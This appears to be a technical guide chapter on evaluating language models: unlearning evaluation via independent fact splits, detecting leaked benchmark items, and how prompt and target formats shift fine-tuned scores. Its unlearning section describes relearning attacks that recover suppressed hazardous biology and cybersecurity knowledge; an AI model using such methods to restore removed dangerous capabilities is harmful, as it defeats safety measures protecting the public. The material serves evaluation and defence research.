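Splitting data by date can unintentionally produce sets that differ in difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, a 2025 study of test-writing for Python programs, compared programs from before and after October 2023, the cutoff for the training data of OpenAI's o3-mini. The model could have done worse on the later programs because it had memorised the earlier ones, but the later programs were also harder, with an average path of 289 statements compared with 220. Models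 whose training data extended past the dates of all the programs also did worse on the later ones.

### Facts that give no help with one another

A grouped split keeps related examples from appearing in both the training and test sets, but training can still teach the model something that helps on the test. This is acceptable if an evaluator only wants the best reachable score, but it matters if the claim is that the model already knew the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a split for the latter case in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

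Unlearning methods train a model to lose dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. After unlearning, the model answers the relevant questions badly, but the knowledge may still be in its weights. Deeb and Roger's criterion for removal is that the weights should give no clue to the answer. If $\theta$ is the original weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning and $Y$ the answer to a question, treated as random, the mutual information must be zero:

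$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0.$$

Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If a model has successfully unlearned this date, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the organization had been founded in 1949.

Researchers can't compute this quantity directly, so they estimate it by retraining the model. They divide the facts into two sets, T and V, and apply the unlearning method to both. They then train the model on T and test it on V, which serves as the test set although the letter stands for validation. If the facts in T don't help the model guess those in V, any accuracy on V above chance must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. Training on T can bring this knowledge out because the unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way.

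The reasoning depends on T and V being independent, meaning that training on T must not raise accuracy on V in a model that never knew either. For instance, a training item stating that Franco died in 1975 would help a model guess when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. Deeb and Roger prepared four datasets with this condition in mind.

| Dataset | Content | How they divided it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Five random folds, four for T and one for V |
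| MMLU | General-knowledge questions | Ten broad categories with little in common: four for T, one for V, five to check that other knowledge survived |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Five folds, four for T and one for V |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random birth years, which the model first had to learn by fine-tuning | Five folds, four for T and one for V |

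WMDP needed heavy filtering. Deeb and Roger removed questions that test a skill through a repeated template, such as working out a program's output, and used a similarity measure to remove questions that might concern the same fact. This left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, which they split into five folds of 157. Most of the removed questions were not really duplicates, so the strict filter shrank the test much more than removing only real duplicates would have.

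The researchers divided each of the four datasets into folds of 157 items, using 628 items for training and 157 for testing. The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The researchers retrained for up to six epochs at six learning rates, with two choices of test set. They picked the best rate and epoch by accuracy on the test set, which inflates the scores somewhat. They estimated that the random choice of items could move a score by up to 5.5 points either way.

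They summarised the results with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after training on T}}.$$

Both models get the same training, so a general benefit such as practice with the question format affects both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. For the three datasets of facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method tested, provided the method had reduced the model's accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5%. The methods had therefore hidden most of the information rather than removing it.

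This recovery rate differs from the share of the gap recovered, which is measured with password-locked models, because it does not subtract the score expected from guessing. If each question has four options and the original model scores 60%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% then means that the model regained about 79% of the difference between the guessing score of 25% and the original 60%.

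On Random Birthdays, by contrast, the rate stayed high for only one unlearning method. It fell below 35% for the other two, which is not far above guessing if the original model knows nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, so unlearning can easily reverse it. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them, and the result changed.

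They also tested the method on knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, reaching 98% accuracy. They then trained only the second half to suppress some people's birthdays and keep others. This lowered accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back up to 83%. The method can still miss knowledge if each fact is hidden in a different way.

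### Does the independence condition hold?

Deeb and Roger checked the condition directly for Random Birthdays. They took a model that had never seen the dataset and trained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Because this was the highest of several results on a small test, luck could account for much of the excess. They could not run the same check on the other three datasets, which produced the 88% figure, because Llama already knew those facts.

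In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a case where the condition fails. They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 fictitious authors, who were invented after the model, Phi-1.5, was released. Training on 100 to 500 of the questions significantly raised accuracy on held-out questions, which they say are about different people. Each author has ten questions, so this is true only if they put all of an author's questions in the same set. If they did, the training must have taught the model patterns in the questions rather than facts.

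WMDP has such patterns. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, examined the filtered cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy. The correct option was the longest in 52% of them, compared with 14% of the rest. A model could learn from T to choose long options and score higher on V without having the knowledge that either set tests, so some of the 88% may come from choosing long options.

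New learning is unlikely to account for most of the gain from fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model scored 64.4% on hazardous biology questions before unlearning, 29.9% after it, and 62.4% after further training on just five samples of other material. A model can hardly learn enough from five samples to explain a rise of more than 30 points.

A direct check needs a model that lacks the facts. Feng and colleagues used a model older than the questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes another option, a model retrained without the target data, which should not recover those data when fine-tuned on the relearning set. Retraining is practical for facts added by fine-tuning but takes a great deal of compute for facts from pretraining.

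Some later studies skip the filtering. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) trained on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and tested on the other 255. This split measures how well an attacker with related questions can do, but it can't separate knowledge that fine-tuning recovered from knowledge that it taught.

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the T and V design but reports the rise in accuracy during retraining instead of a ratio. On Random Birthdays, accuracy rose from 36.9% to 43.9% with the paper's own unlearning method and from 71.3% to 78.3% with an older one. Both count as a recovery of 7 points, although the second model's final accuracy is much higher. Reports should therefore always give the accuracy on V after retraining alongside any summary of it.

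Newer unlearning methods do much better than those of 2024. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, again used 80% of the facts for T and 20% for V. The original model scored 57.6% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. After unlearning and retraining, it scored 54.6% with a standard method and 31.6% with their best combination. Sondej and Yang attribute the earlier failures to how much Deeb and Roger let unlearning damage other abilities. They found that unlearning lasted when they stopped it before general performance had worsened by 0.1%. A low score on V may still reflect under-elicitation.

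This design works for facts but not for most skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practice on some problems should help with others, so no division of the problems would satisfy the independence condition. An evaluator testing a skill can still use different sources for the training and test sets and measure what training achieves, but can't tell from the split alone how much of the ability the model had before training.

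## Finding leaked test items and measuring their effect

Even if evaluators split their own items well, test items can still reach the model through training data from elsewhere or through its original training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers, and sorted it into eight types. Four come from poor separation: having no test set, preparing the training and test data together, using both to choose input features, and having duplicates across the two. A fifth is using inputs the model shouldn't have, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure. In the other three, the test set doesn't fit the claim because it contains data older than the training data, shares people or sources with the training data, or is an unrepresentative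 sample.

A careful split prevents most of these problems. Duplicates are harder to exclude, because the training data may contain a test item in a form that nobody recognises. Removing leaked items from the test can also make the sample unrepresentative again.

### How test items get into the training data

Exact copies of test items still get through filters. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the open model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in the model's RL data, even though the developers had filtered for benchmark items. The developers have since fixed the error.

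Paraphrases and translations can raise scores almost as much as exact copies. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained Llama 2 models on reworded test questions. The 13-billion-parameter model went from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. On MMLU, it went from 54.8% to 85.9% with English paraphrases and to 80.9% with Chinese translations. Paraphrases can also occur by accident. One question in the MATH benchmark's test set is how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and one in its training set is how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. Yang and colleagues found 79 such cases among the 5,000 test problems. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists fragments of solutions and records of discussions as other material that remains after exact copies are removed.

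Evaluators who are short of training items often ask a stronger model to write some. If they use test items as seeds, the new items will be close variants of those items. Test items can also appear in synthetic data by accident. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in the HumanEval programming test. MathInstruct, a collection partly derived from MATH, contained reworded versions of 15.4% of the MATH test.

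A teacher model that has memorised a test can supply test items even when its prompt contains none. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base five solved examples and one test question from MMLU. The model answered the question, then wrote out the next test questions in order, with their options and correct answers. People often generate synthetic data in a similar way, by giving a model a few examples and letting it write more, so a teacher like this could copy the test into the training set. Even a teacher that writes only the solutions may work a memorised answer into the solution to a related problem, and a filter that compares only questions would miss it.

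The ERNIE result also shows that test items were in the model's pretraining data. In all, the model reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions and 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of the HumanEval pairs and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

### How fine-tuning brings out earlier contamination

Contamination from pretraining may have no visible effect until someone fine-tunes the model. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining two versions of each of four small models on 25 billion tokens. For one version, they put five copies of the test items from GSM8K and MBPP (short Python problems) into the first 2 billion tokens. This version initially scored clearly higher on those tests, but the difference was close to zero by the end of pretraining.

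They then fine-tuned both versions on the benchmarks' official training sets, which contained no test items, and the lead returned. It exceeded 2 points in all but one case and reached 4 points for the smallest model. After SFT, the lead appeared only on the contaminated tests. After GRPO, an RL method, a smaller lead also appeared on related tests that had not leaked. The differences are small, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs, but both model families showed the pattern.

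In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) considers it well established that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text. However, Cooper disputes how much of each book Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) recovered in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

An evaluator who compares scores before and after fine-tuning could therefore mistake recovered test answers for elicited ability, even if the fine-tuning data is clean. The evaluator should check the model for contamination after fine-tuning as well as before.

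### Searching the training data

Evaluators can search their own fine-tuning data directly for leaked test items. The simplest check converts both texts to lower case, splits the test item into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) and looks for each one in the training data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, takes about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each benchmark item and drops any training example that contains at least half of one item's phrases.

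This check is fast and finds exact copies, but it misses reworded ones. Yang and colleagues paraphrased a GSM8K problem about a woman who sells eggs, and the longest run of words their version shares with the original is four. N-gram matching also causes false alarms on multiple-choice tests, where different questions may have the same list of options. Some searches accept similar words as well as identical ones. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 benchmark items that only this kind of search flagged and gives the results of checking each by hand.

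The second method converts each text into a vector, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It then compares a test item's vector $u$ with a training item's vector $v$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

and flags pairs above a threshold. No threshold suits every subject. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 might work for abstract algebra but would miss paraphrases in sociology, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

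A third method uses embeddings only to find the closest training items, then uses a language model to check whether each is a version of the test item. Yang and colleagues compared the methods on three MMLU subjects, with 100 matching and 100 random pairs for each comparison. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the subjects; a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Exact copies | English paraphrases | Chinese translations |
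|---|---|---|---|
| 10-word overlap | 0.816–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | 0.980–0.995 | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.939–1 | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 |
| Language model as judge | 1 | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 |

Real training data are harder to search. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This definition includes more general problems with the same solution. They applied published filters to the duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data, and no filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces (a set of contest programming problems) or 0.3% of those for MBPP. These rates are low partly because the definition is broad.

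They also checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against 190 hand-labelled pairs. It caught at least 96% of the pairs labelled as exact or equivalent. Among pairs where one task was a subset of the other, it missed 30.4% from CodeForces and 16.5% from MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

A false-alarm rate of 5.5% sounds low, but the judge looks at many candidates for each test item. If it examines 100 unrelated candidates and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

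$$1 - 0.945^{100} \approx 99.7\%.$$

Even at a rate of 1%, the chance is 63%. An evaluator who trusted every flag would discard nearly the whole test. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model review the flagged pairs. An evaluator with a few hundred test items can read the remaining pairs by hand.

### Testing the model when the data are unavailable

Few developers publish their pretraining data, so evaluators have to look for signs of contamination in the model itself. In a completion test, they give the model part of a test item and check whether it can produce the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500. The model completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any.

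The comparisons matter because a single match can be weak evidence. Cooper gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the usual minimum for showing memorisation, and the end of a short mathematics question may be much shorter. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also cites cases where models completed texts they had never seen in exactly that form. Guessing can't easily explain Qwen's fall from 54.6% to zero on newer questions, though it might explain some of the completions.

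Qin and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the model must produce a matching question, options and answer from a prompt that contains no part of the item. The test still gives false positives on WinoGrande, whose paired sentences differ in one word, because a model shown one sentence can write the other. It flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models. Finding no matches doesn't prove that the training data were clean either, since a model can benefit from an item without reciting it.

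For tasks with hidden grading rules, the evaluator can ask the model to list its instructions and check whether the list includes rules that nobody gave it. Using an automatic judge, Qin and colleagues found such rules for 34 of 66 tasks with Kimi K3.1 Pro and for 6 with the earlier Kimi K3. Some rules are easy to guess. One hidden test checked the vocal ranges of the four parts in a chorale, which are common knowledge. The difference between the two models is therefore better evidence of a leak than any single case.

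Membership tests use the model's probabilities instead of text. The simplest measures the loss on each item and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the model trained on it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half the questions of six benchmarks and tested whether ten detectors could tell the two halves apart. After SFT, the better detectors partly could. A short round of RL on clean data made every detector less accurate, but much of the score inflation remained. One model averaged 45.6% across the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a version trained on clean data throughout. When the researchers contaminated a finished reasoning model as the last step, almost all the detectors did little better than guessing, because training had made the model more confident on the unseen half too.

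Leaked test items are especially hard to detect when they were used in RL, because RL rewards successful answers and doesn't train the model to reproduce a fixed text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, ask the model to solve a problem, then show it that answer and ask for a different solution. They compute the entropy at each token, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next one. If the entropy follows nearly the same pattern in both answers, the model may be stuck on a path that RL rewarded. This method improved on earlier detectors by up to 30% in AUC, a measure of how well a detector ranks trained items above unseen ones. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, also beat detectors based on outputs, by comparing the model's internal activations layer by layer. With all these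 methods, a negative result is weak evidence that an RL-trained model wasn't trained on the test items.

### Scoring with and without the flagged items

Let $f$ be the share of test items that leaked, $a$ the accuracy on clean items and $b$ the accuracy on leaked ones. Then

$$\text{observed score} = (1-f)\,a + f\,b.$$

If 8% of the items leaked, and the model gets 40% of the clean items and 95% of the leaked ones right, the score is 0.92 × 40% + 0.08 × 95% = 44.4%. If the clean and leaked items are equally difficult, leakage has added $f(b-a)$, or 4.4 points. On a test of 500 items, the evaluator could report these results:

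| Items scored | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 222 of 500 | 44.4% |
| Flagged items only | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Without the flagged items | 184 of 460 | 40.0% |
| All items, with flagged ones marked wrong | 184 of 500 | 36.8% |

The last row is what Qin and colleagues call the Anti-Hack score. It underestimates ability, because it counts every flagged item as wrong and the model would have got some of them right without the leak. The error can be very large when most of a test has leaked. ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91.2% to 17.2% under this rule, with 80.1% of the items flagged. These figures imply that it got about 86% of the unflagged items right and 92% of the flagged ones. Leaving out the flagged items would therefore lower the score by about 5 points rather than 74. Even that correction may be too small, since the model could have memorised unflagged items as well.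 On HumanEval, only 6 of the 164 problems remained unflagged, too few to give a useful score, so the evaluator would need new problems.

Missed leaks also make the correction too small. If the detector in the invented example had found only 20 of the 40 leaked items, and the model had got 19 of those 20 right, the score on the remaining items would be 203 out of 480, or 42.3%. Removing the flagged items would correct only about half of the inflation.

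Flagged items may also differ in difficulty from the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data. Removing the duplicated problems leaves a harder test, so the score would fall even if the model had learned nothing from the duplicates. Removing harder items can have the opposite effect. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint describes a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest, and was therefore likely to overstate its accuracy.

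When the leak is in the fine-tuning data, the evaluator can correct for difficulty by removing the matching training examples, retraining the model and scoring the same flagged items. Suppose the retrained model gets 28 of the 40 right, or 70%, and still gets 40% on the others. The leak then added 0.08 × (95% − 70%) = 2 points rather than 4.4, and the corrected score is 42.4%. The 70% estimate comes from only 40 items and has a standard error of about 7 points, but this adds only 0.6 of a point to the error in the total. When the leak is in pretraining, retraining is rarely possible. The evaluator can instead take a model of similar ability that is older than the benchmark and compare its scores on the flagged and unflagged items, which gives a rough estimate of how much easier the flagged items are.

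Rescoring without the leaked items works only if those items don't help the model with the rest. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MBPP, with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 63.0% on that half and to only 48.8% on the other. Leaving out the copied half would have removed most of the inflation. On MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, the same procedure raised accuracy from 66.0% to 87.9% on the copied half and 87.3% on the other, so leaving out the copied half would have barely changed the score. Only a different test could show whether the model had become better at reasoning or only at MuSR.

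## Formatting prompts, answers and training targets

After cleaning the data, the evaluator has to turn each item into a prompt and a target for the model to learn. The question can appear as plain text or inside a chat message, and the target can be a single letter or a page of working. These choices can change the elicited score, sometimes by tens of points, so they are part of the configuration, just like the learning rate.

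### One game of chess in two formats

In *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), Theodore Chapman fine-tuned the chat version of GPT-3.5 to choose good chess moves. In one set of prompts, a single message gave the whole game so far in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nc3", and the model replied with the next move. In the other set, every move was a separate message, with the user playing one colour and the model the other. Both sets contained the same moves in the same order.

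Chapman took random positions from about 6,000 games between people, 500 between versions of the chess program Stockfish and 300 played by GPT-3.5 models. He sampled one move per position at temperature 1 and counted the illegal moves. He also measured regret, which is how much worse Stockfish rated the position after the model's move than after Stockfish's own move.

Before fine-tuning, the wording of the prompt made a large difference. Repeating the task at the end of the user's message helped, while adding examples of correctly written moves hurt. Among the prompts that almost always produced a recognisable move, the best led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues plain text instead of chatting, made illegal moves only 0.25% of the time as black and 0.1% as white.

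He then fine-tuned a separate copy on each format with a best-of-N method, in which the model proposes several moves and trains on the best one. The differences due to wording mostly disappeared, and the five models trained on single-message prompts largely chose the same moves. The models trained on separate messages still made clearly more illegal moves and agreed much less with one another. None of the fine-tuned models matched the plain-text model's rate of legal moves.

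Chapman concludes that a fine-tuned score in one format does not usefully bound the score in another, and that it is very weak evidence of what many people trying different formats could achieve. Chess seems to provide a counterexample, which is enough to refute a general bound. The second claim is much harder to support from a single task and model. Fabien Roger, who worked on the password-locked models, asked in reply how many examples Chapman had used and whether he had tried several learning rates, epochs and seeds. If not, the models trained on separate messages may have needed more or better training. Roger also asked how much of the gap was an exploration problem. A format that makes the model propose bad moves may also produce worse training data, because the best of a few proposals may still be bad. He suggested a narrower title, which the post now has.

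The choice of measure also matters. At temperature 1, a model that gives illegal moves a total probability of 5% will play one 5% of the time, even if its most probable move is always legal. The gap between formats was less visible in regret, but Chapman compared regret only on positions where no model in the group had moved illegally, which were probably the easier ones.

Later tests suggest that chat formats can hide chess ability that a better prompt brings out. Willison (2024) describes how the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two most effective changes were adding three examples and having the model repeat the whole game before each move. Examples had worsened play in Chapman's tests, so it is hard to predict which changes will help.

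Chapman also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to classify the sentiment of 256 tweets, using four pairs of labels: 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the reverse, the words Positive and Negative, and the arbitrary words Vertical and Horizontal. All four versions learned the task and could do it in French. When the prompt asked for the opposite of the usual evaluation, only the models with natural labels (1 for positive, or the words Positive and Negative) ever succeeded. So a model trained with one label format can do well on validation items and still fail a test that differs from them.

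A fine-tuned score in one format is still a lower estimate of the best score achievable within the budget, because the same budget could be spent on another format. In the chess experiments, the separate-message prompts already scored worse before fine-tuning, so comparing prompts at that stage, which takes little compute, would have pointed to the better format. An evaluator can compare several formats this way, then fine-tune on the best two and choose between them using validation data.

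### Chat templates and system prompts

A chat template is the set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Chat models have been trained extensively on their own template, but a base model, which has had only the initial training on general text, may have had little exposure to it. If only the training examples or only the test prompts use the template, the model may print the markers as text, invent a new user message or fail to stop. It may also answer in the right form but less accurately, which is harder to notice.

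A model's own template isn't always the best choice. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared prompts with and without the template on 200 mathematics questions, and all six models were less accurate with it, usually by a lot. Fine-tuning might close such a gap, but the chess results suggest that we can't rely on it to do so.

With some training set-ups, the model does not learn the chat template. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a LoRA-trained Llama 3.1 8B did not follow the template until the researchers also trained its output layer, the final part of the network, which scores each possible next token. Qwen3-8B already used its template correctly as a base model. An evaluator who left the output layer untrained in both models would have under-elicited Llama for a reason unrelated to the task.

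Many templates also insert a default system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, even if the evaluator doesn't ask for one. The default for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an instruction to put the final answer in a LaTeX box, which draws a frame around it. In a pilot reported in *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) replaced this default with a different request for a boxed letter, and Lyu's program then couldn't read an answer in 45% of the model's outputs. A sudden rise in unreadable answers is therefore a sign that the system prompt has changed. The surest check is to print the full text that the model receives in training and in testing, including markers, and compare the two.

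### Bare answers or reasoning first

Fine-tuning a reasoning model on answers alone can lower its score because it teaches the model to skip the reasoning. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step gives them more computation and a result to build on. If the training targets contain no steps, the model can reduce its loss by going straight to the answer.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured this in four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained each for three epochs on chemistry questions whose answers came with short explanations but no separate reasoning. They then tested the models on chemistry, programming and the mathematics problems in GSM8K. After training, Qwen3-8B produced complete reasoning for only 60% of the mathematics problems and got 80% of them right. Where it did reason, it got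 98% right. These figures imply an accuracy of about 53% on the rest:

$$\frac{80 - 0.60 \times 98}{0.40} = 53.$$

The problems on which the model still reasoned may have been easier, so the lost reasoning need not explain the whole difference.

Accuracy on the trained task did not reveal this problem. On the chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped reasoning altogether while their accuracy rose to 50–57%. An evaluator who looked only at the score would have thought training was going well, and would not have known whether a version that still reasoned could do better.

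Twist and colleagues found that the way the training data represented the missing reasoning also mattered, comparing an empty reasoning block with no block. Llama-R1-8B reasoned on 100% of the GSM8K problems after training with empty blocks and on 58% after training without them, while Qwen3-8B did better without them. Each model did worse with its own default format.

One remedy is to add reasoning from another model to the training targets. Trained on targets with reasoning from GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B reached 55% on chemistry and kept most of its reasoning. It worked badly for Olmo-3-7B, which produced complete reasoning for only 22% of the GSM8K problems after this training. RL and expert iteration may avoid this problem, since the model trains on reasoning it wrote itself.

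A mismatch can also arise if the evaluator turns on reasoning only for the test. In *GRADE* (2026), a study of how well models judge AI tutors, a LoRA-trained model's score on one criterion fell from 0.72 to 0.22 when its thinking mode was on. The reasoning block was empty, and the model wrote solutions to mathematics problems instead of the labels it had learned. Before fine-tuning, thinking mode had made almost no difference. Evaluators should therefore report how many outputs contain complete reasoning, as well as how many are correct.

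Longer answers don't always score higher. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first found that fine-tuning lowered common-sense accuracy by 3.0 points. When the researchers asked for only a letter on the same 300 questions, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. But on logic questions, the letter-only prompt lowered the original model's accuracy to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

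### Multiple choice or free response

A model trained on multiple-choice questions may reply with a lone letter when the test asks for free responses. Training on free responses and testing on multiple choice produces explanations that never name an option. An evaluator can score multiple choice either by checking the answer the model writes or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the letters.

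Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tried both methods on 1,000 MMLU questions with a model recorded as Qwen3-14B. Written answers scored 77.2% without examples in the prompt and 75.2% with five. Comparing probabilities after a plain-text prompt gave 75.8%. But when Verma used the chat template and compared the probabilities of the answer letters as the first token of the reply, the score was 21.1%, because the model did not reliably put its answer there. A score near or below chance from a model that writes sensible answers is a strong sign of this problem. The gap between first-token scoring and written answers was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so a method that works for one model needs checking on the next.

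### Which tokens count in the loss

Training programs can leave some tokens out of the loss, a practice called masking. For a text with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the average loss becomes

$$\ell = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the others. Usually only the answer counts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that training on the prompt wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise prompts. The waste is greatest when answers are short. With a 900-token prompt and a one-letter answer, the answer accounts for 1 of 901 tokens in an unmasked loss, so the loss can fall a long way while the model learns little about answering.

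Masking the prompt doesn't always help. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B averaged 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without it. Excluding English and French widened the 0.7-point gap to 2.1 points. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to answer first and justify the answer afterwards. Leaving the answer out of the loss raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.2 points on average over three seeds. Evaluators can use validation data to choose what to mask.

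For reasoning models, the mask can also cover an empty reasoning block, so that training doesn't reward the model for leaving it empty. This preserved much more of the reasoning in three of Twist and colleagues' four models. But with masking, Qwen3-8B peaked at only 44–47% on chemistry, compared with 55% when it was trained on GPT-5-mini's reasoning.

A faulty mask can be hard to spot. Some programs find the answer by searching for the marker that opens the model's turn. If the evaluator changes the template but not the search marker, the program may find no tokens to count, and the model then learns nothing. If the mask includes the user's turns and excludes the model's, the model may respond to questions by writing more questions. Printing a few training examples with the counted tokens highlighted will reveal both errors.

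### Truncated examples and missing end tokens

Training programs also cut examples at a maximum length. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a 3,000-token solution loses its last 952 tokens, including the final answer. Training on many such examples teaches the model to work through a problem without reaching a conclusion. The training loss may look normal, so the evaluator should count the examples over the limit before training.

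The program running the model stops when the model produces the end-of-answer token. Training programs need a padding token to fill out the shorter examples in a batch, and they leave padding out of the loss. As *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) points out, if the end token is also used for padding, it is left out of the loss too, and the model never learns when to stop. The model may then give the right answer and keep writing, perhaps with a new question, until it reaches the token limit. A marking program that takes the last number in the output would mark a correct answer wrong.

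### Extracting the answer

The marking program has to find the answer in the output before checking it. Suppose the 400 questions about network faults have four options each, and the program accepts a response only if it starts with the right letter. If B is correct, the program accepts "B, the router" but rejects "The answer is B". Before fine-tuning, the model chooses the right option 200 times but starts only 120 of those responses with the letter. All the training targets start with the letter, so after fine-tuning the model chooses the right option 208 times and starts 206 of those responses with the letter.

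| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option chosen | 200 (50.0%) | 208 (52.0%) | +2.0 points |
| Marked correct | 120 (30.0%) | 206 (51.5%) | +21.5 points |
| Right but marked wrong | 80 (20.0%) | 2 (0.5%) | −19.5 points |

The measured gain is 21.5 points, but 19.5 points (91%) come from the change in format, and the other 2 could easily be chance. The elicited score of 51.5% is nearly right, but the 30% measured before fine-tuning is much too low. An evaluator who trusted it would conclude that fine-tuning had brought out a large hidden ability. If the training targets had been worked solutions with the letter at the end, the same scoring program would have marked nearly every answer wrong after fine-tuning, and training would have seemed to destroy the ability.

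Lyu found effects of this size in real models by scoring the same outputs with several extractors, which are programs that find the answer in a model's output. Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained further with RL on mathematics each answered 500 school science questions. The original model mostly stated its answers in ordinary sentences, while the RL version tended to box them.

| Where the extractor looks | Measured gain from RL |
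|---|---|
| Only in the box | +30.6 points |
| In the box or in a clearly stated answer (Lyu's own) | +9.8 points |
| In the box first, then for letters anywhere in the text | +1.0 point |
| In a line that starts with "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Across four pairs of 7-billion-weight models, 82% of the gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared when Lyu's extractor was used. The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses. Lyu used the box-reading extractors on tests their makers had not used them for, so 82% isn't an estimate of the error in published results. For a pair of 32-billion-weight models, the share was about 2%, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked.

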